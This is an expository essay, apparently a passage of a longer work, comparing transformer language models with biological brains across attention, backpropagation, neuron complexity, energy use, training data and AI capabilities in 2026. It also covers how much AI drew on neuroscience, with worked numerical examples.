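| river | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | (0.5, 0.5) |

If the first number in each value stands for water and the second for money, "bank" on its own is (0.5, 0.5), half of each. Mixing it with "river" gives 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0.5, 0.5), or about (0.87, 0.13), which is mostly water. "River" draws only on itself, because a model that writes from left to right blocks attention to later tokens. In a real model, single numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

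Dividing by √d keeps long vectors from producing large scores, which would make softmax give nearly all the weight to one token. Without this division, "river" would have received a weight of 0.88 even in this small example. *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that a transformer also runs several attention calculations in parallel, each with its own learned weights, and adds the result to the input vector, so the original information survives.

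Nobody has shown that any brain circuit carries out the attention calculation used in transformers. Attention requires an exact record of every earlier token, which can mean many thousands of words, whereas people quickly forget exact wording. Sachs (1967), in *Recognition Memory for Syntactic and Semantic Aspects of Connected Discourse*, found that within about half a minute listeners had mostly stopped noticing changes in a sentence's wording, though they still noticed changes in its meaning. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, designed a theoretical circuit of neurons and astrocytes, cells that wrap around synapses, that could carry out the attention calculation. Their design makes biological attention conceivable, but they did not find the circuit in an animal.

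After attention, each token's vector passes through a feed-forward layer of artificial neurons, the part of a transformer most like a network of biological neurons. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has 49,152 of these artificial neurons. But signals pass through the 96 layers once, in a fixed order, while most connected areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, send signals to each other in both directions. A transformer forms a loop only by taking its own output back in as input, one token at a time.

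Finally, the model turns the last vector for "bank" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the only candidates were "erosion", "was" and "loan", with scores of 2, 1 and −1, their probabilities would be about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. People's brains also anticipate words. Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, found a distinctive electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word that made no sense in its sentence. Nobody knows whether a brain computes anything like a probability for every word a person knows.

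A model normally answers millions of people with exactly the same weights. Those weights don't change as it works, so whatever it picks up during a task has to stay in the text it is working on. A person's synapses, by contrast, change during a conversation.

### Training by backpropagation

Developers first train a language model on existing text, where the next token is already known. If that token is "erosion" and the model gave it a probability of 70.5%, the model's error is −ln(0.705), or about 0.35. A probability of 100% would have made the error zero. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

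A network with two weights is enough to show the method. It multiplies an input of 1 by w₁ = 0.5 to get a hidden value h of 0.5, then multiplies that by w₂ = 2 to get an output of 1. The right answer is 2, so the output is off by −1. If the developers measure error as half the square of this difference, the error changes with each weight at these rates:

- for w₂: −1 × h = −0.5
- for w₁: −1 × w₂ × input = −2

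Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. If the program raises each weight by a tenth of the size of its rate, w₂ becomes 2.05, w₁ becomes 0.7, and the output rises from 1 to 1.435. Training a large language model repeats this process for hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of tokens.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program makes whatever led to good results more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model it released in September 2026, credits both stages. Brains have something comparable to reinforcement learning. Neurons that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. But dopamine spreads to large numbers of cells at once, so it is a poor guide to which of a billion synapses was responsible for the result.

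### Why backpropagation is hard to find in a brain

The rate for w₁ in the example includes w₂. A computer can look up w₂, but in a brain w₂ would be the strength of a synapse further along the pathway, and the earlier neuron has no known way of reading it. Chemical synapses carry fast signals in one direction only. A brain could have a separate set of return connections, but each would have to keep matching the strength of its forward counterpart as that strength changed. Stephen Grossberg, who models neural networks mathematically, pointed out this difficulty in 1987. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, raised similar doubts in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989).

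The timing of backpropagation is also hard to reconcile with the brain. Backpropagation runs the network forwards, stores every intermediate value, sends the errors backwards, and only then changes the weights. The backward pass must not change the stored values, but in the cortex, feedback alters the activity of the neurons it reaches. People also don't stop seeing in order to learn from what they saw.

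In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) got round the matching problem by sending errors backwards through fixed random weights. In the two-weight example, that would mean replacing w₂ with an arbitrary fixed number when calculating the change to w₁. The first corrections may be wrong, but the forward weights gradually shift until they roughly agree with the random ones, and the corrections become useful. Networks trained this way recognised handwritten digits about as well as those trained with backpropagation.

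It did far worse on harder problems. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov and colleagues, 2018) tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found a wide gap between it and backpropagation. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout and colleagues, 2019) nearly closed the gap by letting the return connections learn to match the forward ones from local activity. So the weights don't need to be copied exactly, at least in simulation, but keeping the two sets of connections aligned seems to matter.

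Another proposal is predictive coding. Each level of the network predicts the activity of the level below, and separate neurons signal the difference. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network with Local Hebbian Synaptic Plasticity*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) proved that under certain conditions such a network can change its connections in nearly the same way as backpropagation, with each synapse using only the activity of the two neurons it connects. There is some evidence for neurons that signal errors. In *Sensorimotor mismatch signals in primary visual cortex of the behaving mouse*, Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener (2012) had mice run through a virtual corridor. When they froze the picture while a mouse was still running, many neurons responded strongly. But neurons could respond this way without passing corrections back through several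 layers.

A third group of models uses the shape of the cortex's pyramidal neurons, which have one set of dendrites near the cell body and another far away, near the surface of the cortex. If ordinary input arrives at the near set and feedback at the far set, a neuron can keep the two apart without separate phases. *Burst-dependent synaptic plasticity can coordinate learning in hierarchical circuits* (Payeur and colleagues, 2021) suggests that feedback turns single spikes into rapid bursts, and that the rate of bursts determines whether synapses strengthen or weaken.

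The most direct test so far comes from Mark Harnett's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni and colleagues (2023) trained mice to turn a pattern on a screen using only the activity of eight to ten chosen neurons. Activity in half of these neurons turned the pattern towards the target, and activity in the other half turned it away. The researchers therefore knew which neurons should become more active, which is almost never possible in an ordinary task. They compared signals in each neuron's far dendrites with those in its cell body. The difference carried information about reward and error, with opposite signs for the two groups, and predicted how each neuron's activity changed with learning.

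This is good evidence that individual neurons can receive their own corrections, which a blanket signal such as dopamine could not provide. It doesn't show that the corrections come from anything like a chain of multiplications through many layers. The slow dendritic plateaus that Kampa and Maffei favour could also change synapses quickly without such a calculation. Some theorists doubt that brains use backpropagation even approximately. Song and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that neurons first settle into the activity that would have produced the right answer, and synapses then change to preserve it. In their simulations, this disturbed earlier learning less than backpropagation did.

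### What one biological neuron can compute

A single artificial neuron with a threshold can't compute exclusive or, which means firing when exactly one of two inputs is active. It must not fire without input, so its threshold must be above zero. Each input alone must reach the threshold, so both together will also reach it, and the neuron will fire when it shouldn't. A network with a middle layer can compute exclusive or. So can a single dendrite, according to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, which reviews experiments on dendrites that produce calcium-based electrical pulses. These pulses are largest when the input just reaches the threshold, and they shrink as the input gets stronger.

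According to the same review, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that an artificial network needed two layers to predict one pyramidal neuron's firing rate, with the middle layer standing for the dendrites. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) set a harder target in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of a rat's pyramidal neuron and trained networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. These networks needed five to eight layers.

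Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reports that researchers traced a neuron's computational complexity to its branching dendrites and to one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. This receptor lets current through only if neurotransmitter binds to it while the membrane's voltage is already raised. Neighbouring synapses that are active together therefore boost one another, so the neuron does not simply add up its inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single middle layer was enough to mimic the neuron.

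Idan Segev's group has since compared human and rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues), a preprint of a study published in a journal in July 2026. They simulated 12 neurons from each species, three from each of four depths of the cortex. This time they used the same network design to imitate every neuron, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it predicted each neuron's spikes. They trained the network three times per neuron, from different starting weights.

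They scored the predictions by a standard measure called the AUC. It is the probability that the network gives a higher spike score to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without, so 1 is perfect. From this they calculated a complexity index:

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2

The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when the AUC is 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.3803 and the rat neurons 0.2244. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the Hugging Face page where the researchers shared their trained networks, lists the value for every neuron. The lowest human value, 0.3146, is higher than the highest rat value, 0.2510.

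Much of the difference came from the synapses, since human NMDA receptors in the simulations were denser and responded more steeply to voltage. When the researchers gave every neuron rat synapses, the gap shrank but the human neurons still scored higher. The total surface area of a neuron's dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of human neurons in the upper layers of the cortex have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, against 5.5 for rodent ones. The use of three-layer networks doesn't seem to explain the result either. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the same group tried networks of several depths on one human and one rat neuron, and the human one was harder to imitate at every depth.

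It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Converting the averages back gives an AUC of about 0.994 for the human neurons and 0.997 for the rat neurons, so a small network imitated both very well, though its gap from a perfect score was about twice as large for the human ones. All 24 neurons were simulated, and they received random inputs rather than those of a working brain. In *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a press release about the study, Steigman (2026) claims that human neurons can do more complex computations than those of "other mammals", but the researchers compared them only with rat neurons.

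A neuron can also be hard to imitate even if the brain doesn't use all its complexity. Predicting the exact current through a real transistor, with its heat and manufacturing flaws, would take an elaborate model too, yet a computer uses the transistor only as a switch. We don't yet know how much of a neuron's extra complexity helps a person think. The experiments do show that a modest network of artificial neurons can model one pyramidal neuron well, though a single artificial neuron can't.

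### Speed, energy and training data

Spikes travel at about 0.5 to 10 metres per second along bare axons and at up to 150 metres per second along axons with a fatty insulating layer, according to the textbook *Neuroscience*, edited by Dale Purves and colleagues. Light travels through the optical fibres that link computers at about 200 million metres per second.

Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, but language models are much closer to human speed because a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and runs on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that can move about 3,350 billion bytes per second. The model can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48, tokens per second for a single user. That is roughly 36 words per second, about 14 times as fast as a person talks. A brain doesn't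 have to fetch its "weights" because it stores them in the synapses that use them.

The brain uses much less power than today's AI hardware. Zador and colleagues put its power use at 20 watts, as does ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimates that the brain uses 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or 25 watts for 86 billion. One H100 chip can draw 700 watts. By Meta's figures, training its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights in 2024 took 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or up to 21,600 megawatt-hours for the chips alone. That is up to about 6,000 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours that a 20-watt brain uses in its first 20 years.

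A trained model uses nearly as little energy as a brain to give a short answer. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) reports that a typical text request to Google's Gemini took 0.24 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. Long tasks take a model far more energy. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles, values the energy a brain uses in a 90-minute test session at 0.6 cents. Running GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's full set of test games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. That price includes much besides electricity, but the brain very probably still uses far less energy.

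Brains and many recent language models save energy by keeping most of their parts inactive. Lennie (2003) calculated in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* that the cortex's energy supply may let fewer than 1% of its neurons be highly active at once. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, or about 6%, for each token.

The largest difference is in the amount of training data, if we count only words. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model was trained on more than 100,000 times as many. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the difference at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

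Counting experience other than language can reverse the comparison. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had read. Much of what we see is repetitive, so the raw amount of data overstates how much there is to learn from it. Children also start with a brain shaped by evolution, though the human genome fits in under 800 megabytes. People very probably do learn more from less data, but nobody has a fair estimate of the difference.

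### What AI systems can do in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of simple video games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With that software, and at its highest setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines.

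The two scores also show how much a system with fixed weights depends on the information it keeps from one step to the next. A person playing the same games learns partly through changes in their synapses, whereas Astra has to rebuild its understanding from notes and stored reasoning.

OpenAI's own results are more uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. OpenAI has since released a successor, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new model for the hardest projects.

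The most striking single achievement came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on computer-checked mathematics certified the 17-million-line proof the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The work was joint, but Claude's share of it was well beyond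 what almost any person could do.

Whether any of this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends partly on the definition. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing on Astra with those words. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra qualifies. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports objections from Australian specialists, and *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) points out that the term's meaning has shifted since it was used only in technical papers.

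LeCun's objection concerns learning and physical skill. When Elon Musk declared after the Riemann proof that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still lack a car that can drive itself anywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without practice, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes one reader who replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another who said that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

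The reply about the 17 years is fair, but it only weakens LeCun's point about driving lessons. It doesn't explain why a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can't clear a table as well as a child. If intelligence means competence at many kinds of task, these systems have a lot of it in computer work and much less in manual work. Someone who thinks that is enough can say that the first intelligent machines already exist and were built without copying a brain. Someone who agrees with LeCun can still hold that the missing abilities will require a way of learning closer to the brain's.

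### Which differences are radical?

A transformer resembles a brain most closely in its components. Like a brain, it stores what it has learned in the strengths of a vast number of connections, each of which matters little on its own, and its units combine many inputs in a non-linear way. Real neurons are far more complicated than a transformer's units, but the single-neuron experiments suggest that a larger network can make up the difference.

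AI systems and brains differ much more in memory and learning. A transformer can consult an exact record of thousands of earlier words, which no person can do, but doing a task does not change its weights. Those weights are also separate from the machine that runs them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, stressed in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) that engineers can load the same weights onto many computers and pool what each copy learns. A person's knowledge is tied to the cells of one brain, and other people can learn it only through speech, writing or example. Making artificial neurons more detailed would not remove this difference, because it comes from digital hardware.

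It is harder to say how closely the learning rule resembles the brain's. Brains almost certainly don't use textbook backpropagation, but Harnett's mouse experiments make it plausible that neurons receive individual corrections, and several approximations of backpropagation would work in principle. For now, the spacecraft is a fair comparison for how these systems remember and share what they know. It exaggerates the difference in basic components, because a rocket has nothing that corresponds to a wing, while a transformer has something that roughly corresponds to a synapse.

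## Did AI need ideas from neuroscience, and does it still?

The weighted connection came into AI from the study of nerves. Most other parts of a modern AI system have more mixed origins, and some have nothing to do with brains.

### Where the components came from

In the table below, neuroscience is the study of nervous systems, and psychology the study of behaviour and mental abilities. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) counts psychology as part of neuroscience, which makes AI seem to have drawn more on brain research. Demis Hassabis is a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

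| Component | How it entered AI | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | McCulloch and Pitts turned nerve cells into logical units in 1943 | Neuroscience |
| Layered learning | Rosenblatt trained one layer of weights in 1958; Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained several in 1965 by fitting equations to data | Psychology, then mathematics |
| Convolution | Kunihiko Fukushima based a program on Hubel and Wiesel's findings in 1980; Yann LeCun trained a similar one with backpropagation in 1989 | Neuroscience |
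| Reinforcement learning | Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built on experiments with animals in the early 1980s, and on the mathematics of control | Psychology and mathematics |
| Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method for calculating derivatives in 1970; psychologists and computer scientists popularised its use in networks in 1986 | Mathematics |
| Attention | Dzmitry Bahdanau and two colleagues added it to a translation program in 2014 | Engineering, with a loose link to psychology |
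| Large-scale training | Graphics chips and huge collections of photographs and text made it practical from about 2012 | Engineering |

Convolution is the clearest example of an idea that AI took from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while complex cells responded to the same angle anywhere in a small area. They suggested that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells. Fukushima's program, the neocognitron, alternated layers modeled on the two types of cell. It also used the same weights at every position, so what it learned about a shape in one corner applied to the whole image.

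Convolution slides one small set of weights across an image, which leaves a network far fewer weights to learn. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, connecting every pixel to every unit in a layer of the same size takes about 2.5 billion weights. A three-by-three filter needs nine. LeCun's network, which read handwritten digits from American postal codes, had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights.

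Hebb and Rosenblatt had already supplied the idea of learning by changing connections before backpropagation. Backpropagation added only the calculation, which is an application of the chain rule in calculus. *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore misdescribes the method's origin when it presents backpropagation as an imitation of how synapses change. Brain researchers do deserve credit, though, because, as Hassabis and colleagues point out, a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first appreciated what the method meant for understanding intelligence.

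Hassabis and colleagues also link attention to primate vision, which concentrates on one location after another. This comparison fits some image programs of the early 2010s that took a series of glimpses at a picture, but it fits the translation program less well. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled thinking of school translation exercises, in which his eyes moved back and forth between two texts. His co-author Yoshua Bengio suggested the word "attention" when the paper was nearly finished.

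Other claims that neuroscience inspired AI also look weaker on inspection. Both Hassabis and colleagues and Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) trace dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the randomness of real neurons. But when Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described the method in *Dropout*, they compared it to sexual reproduction, which mixes genes so that no gene can rely on particular partners. Hassabis and colleagues also write that theories of the hippocampus directly inspired experience replay, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again. That may be true of DeepMind's own game-playing program, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin published the technique in 1992, three years before the best-known of those theories appeared.

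### Dopamine and reinforcement learning

Most of the ideas that reinforcement learning borrowed came from psychology, although people often credit neuroscience. Experiments on rats had shown that animals learn from surprise. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound that is later added to the light, because the light already predicts the food. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this as a rule in which learning depends on the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected.

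Their rule treated each trial as a single event. It could not explain why an animal that has learned to value a light will also come to value a sound that predicts only the light. Sutton and Barto's answer was temporal difference learning, or TD learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one. The error at each moment is:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at that moment, V is the total future reward the learner predicts, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner can adjust its predictions before it sees the final outcome, because a change in its own prediction is already informative.

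Suppose a light comes on and, after a short wait, a monkey gets juice worth 1. All predictions start at zero, γ is 1, and the learner corrects each error completely. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the prediction just before it stays at zero.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
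| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth, without juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The error moves back from the juice to the light, and turns negative if the juice doesn't arrive. Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern when he recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. Before training, most of these neurons fired a burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

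Researchers who knew both fields noticed the match in the mid-1990s. Schultz, Dayan and Montague described it in full in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), where they also state that data on animals' behaviour originally inspired the TD algorithm. By then, a program using TD learning already played backgammon at close to championship level. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the preprint of the paper that proposed the artificial beaver, Zador, Richards and colleagues cite the 1997 article among the insights that led to reinforcement learning, but TD learning came before that article.

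The same thing happened two decades later. Computer scientists found that programs learned better if they predicted a range of possible rewards instead of only the average. One method uses many predictors, some of which react more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a predictor that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles at 7.5, and one that does the reverse settles at 2.5. In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) describe how they and a Harvard laboratory then looked for this pattern in recordings from mice. Some dopamine cells behaved as if they expected large rewards and others as if they expected small ones, and the cells that reacted more strongly to good surprises tended to predict larger rewards.

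In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and her colleagues proposed an alternative to the TD account of dopamine, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to see what came before it (*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, The Transmitter). Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the accounts in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals During Associative Learning* by giving mice extra rewards. Unexpected extra rewards reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, but extra rewards signaled by a separate cue changed neither. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that dopamine neurons do signal TD errors, provided that the theory takes account of what the animal believes is happening.

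Dabney and Kurth-Nelson argue that finding an algorithm in the brain should increase confidence that AI research is on the right track. That confidence could help a company decide where to spend its money. But if researchers find the match after engineers already have the algorithm, it can't show that the engineers needed the brain to find it.

### Two readings of the history

Hassabis and colleagues think this history supports studying the brain. They argue that there are many possible designs for an intelligent machine and few are likely to work, so researchers should start from the only known example. Zador and colleagues similarly say that modern AI began with researchers trying to understand brains. Both groups concede that recent AI has made less use of neuroscience.

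Hassabis had been blunter in 2012, when he wrote in a short essay in *Nature* that AI researchers had "mostly ignored the brain" as a source of algorithms. That same year, a convolutional network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest and set off the boom in deep learning. If Hassabis was right, the boom began while most of the field was ignoring neuroscience, even though AlexNet's layout came from it.

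Sutton (2019) drew a very different conclusion from the history of AI. He argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that make good use of growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if their computing budget were fixed, so they build in what they know about a problem. This helps at first, but then computers get much cheaper, and a simpler method that searches or learns on a larger scale overtakes theirs.

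Sutton's examples include Deep Blue's search through chess moves and a 1970s speech recognition competition. Some entrants in that competition used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical programs that used less of this knowledge and more computation. He sees the same pattern in computer vision, though he grants that modern networks still use convolution.

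Brooks (2019) focused on that exception in *A Better Lesson*. People designed convolutional networks to recognize objects anywhere in a picture, and he thought that a network would need an enormous amount of computation to learn this for itself. In his view, people now applied their ingenuity to designing the network instead of giving the program knowledge.

Sutton's argument leaves room for ideas from neuroscience, though it can sound hostile to them. He warns against building in "how we think we think", meaning people's ideas about their own minds and about the world. A learning rule taken from the brain would be a general method of the sort he recommends. His own TD learning, which he developed from research on animals, is an example. The disagreement is over how much such borrowings contributed compared with computation and mathematics.

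### What would separate the two readings?

One test is to remove a borrowed component and see what happens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2021) removed convolution in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each picture into 196 square patches and gave these to a transformer as if they were words. Trained on 1.3 million images, the transformer did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but trained on 300 million it did slightly better. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two designs perform about equally when given similar, very large amounts of computation.

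Brooks was right that convolution saves effort, but networks can learn to do without it. Convolution, an idea taken from the cat's visual system, was a good substitute for data when data was scarce. This is strong evidence for Sutton's view of vision, although the transformer that replaced convolution still consists largely of artificial neurons in layers.

AlexNet needed both more computation and a design that could use it. It had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs on two graphics cards made for video games. LeCun had published the basic design 23 years earlier, so cheaper computation and more data explain why it won in 2012 and not in 1989, but not why it beat its rivals. AlexNet missed the right label in its five best guesses for 15% of the pictures, while the next-best entry, which used features that people had designed, missed it for 26%.

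If people or programs reach an idea without looking at brains, AI probably didn't depend on the brain for it. In *AutoML-Zero* (Real and colleagues, 2020), a program evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations and arrived at small neural networks trained by backpropagation. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning rule that a program found by trial and error and that beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. The researchers found signs that the rule corrects earlier predictions using later ones, as TD learning does. But people who already knew about neural networks and reinforcement learning set up both searches, so the rediscoveries were only partly independent.

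None of this can show what would have happened without the borrowing, because AI has only one history, and neuroscience, mathematics and computing all advanced during it. Engineers might have found convolution through signal processing a few years later, or they might have given up on neural networks. Transformers can now do without convolution, but that doesn't settle the question either. Companies paid for the research that led to transformers because convolutional networks had succeeded.

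Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that transformers became dominant because they suit graphics chips, not because they are the best design for intelligence. If so, Sutton's general methods won partly because suitable chips already existed.

Nearly all the ideas that AI clearly borrowed from neuroscience and psychology date from before 1990. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, acknowledges that many modern advances have no clear parallel in biology. Zador and colleagues regard the lack of recent borrowing as a missed opportunity, because neuroscientists have learned so much since 1990. But we would also expect little recent borrowing if AI had already taken the most useful ideas.

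### Learning after deployment and from few examples

Zador and colleagues propose a large public programme to find out which. They want to train researchers in both fields, build a shared computing platform on the scale of a particle accelerator, and test virtual animals, from worms to primates, in roughly the order the real ones evolved. They base their case for this "NeuroAI" on animal abilities that machines lack.

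One is learning on the job. A network that learns a second task by changing its weights tends to overwrite the first, whereas some strengthened synapses in the brain become harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind copied this in 2017 with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the network's error:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the first task, Fᵢ measures how much that task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly the network protects old knowledge. Moving a weight with F = 10 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving one with F = 0.1 by 1, so training on the new task mostly changes weights that matter little to the first.

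Elastic weight consolidation works in some settings and fails badly in others. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias trained networks on the ten digits two at a time, then tested whether they could tell all ten apart. Networks using elastic weight consolidation got about 20% right, roughly what a network would score if it remembered only the last pair. Networks that replayed imitations of earlier examples got about 90%. Replay resembles something the brain does, but Lin's work shows that engineers could arrive at it without drawing on neuroscience.

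Sutton himself thinks current AI lacks something that animals have. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that language models don't learn from the consequences of their actions, and said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. But the remedy may not come from studying animals. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, showed that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn during a long series of tasks, and that resetting a few little-used units to random weights kept them learning.

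In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz and colleagues at Google tried a more brain-like approach. They presented Hope, a language model whose parts update at different speeds, and compared this with the brain's rhythms. Hope predicted text better than a transformer of similar size, but they tested it only up to 1.3 billion weights. AI companies have meanwhile relied on written notes, longer inputs and frequent new models, which reduce the need for continual learning without providing it.

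The most revealing recent test concerns learning from few examples. In 2025 Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose fast and slow modules are modelled on the different timescales on which brain regions work. It had only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training puzzles, but scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each come with a few worked examples. Some far larger language models scored lower.

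ARC Prize checked the result and got 32% on puzzles it had kept private. It then replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and found little difference. Although the brain had inspired the program, most of the benefit came from making it revise its answer repeatedly. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* dropped the biological justification and reached about 45% with one tiny network of 7 million weights.

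Large conventional models have also improved at such tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no AI system had yet passed the Turing test. Three years later, Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported that judges who chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

### Physical skill

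The case for NeuroAI is stronger in robotics, because machines still do much worse at manual work than at computer work. Zador and colleagues recommend copying the way nervous systems divide the control of movement between levels, with the lower levels able to act partly on their own. In people, according to Stanford HAI, the spinal cord corrects a movement within about 20 milliseconds, the motor cortex makes more sophisticated corrections in about 50, and conscious correction takes longer.

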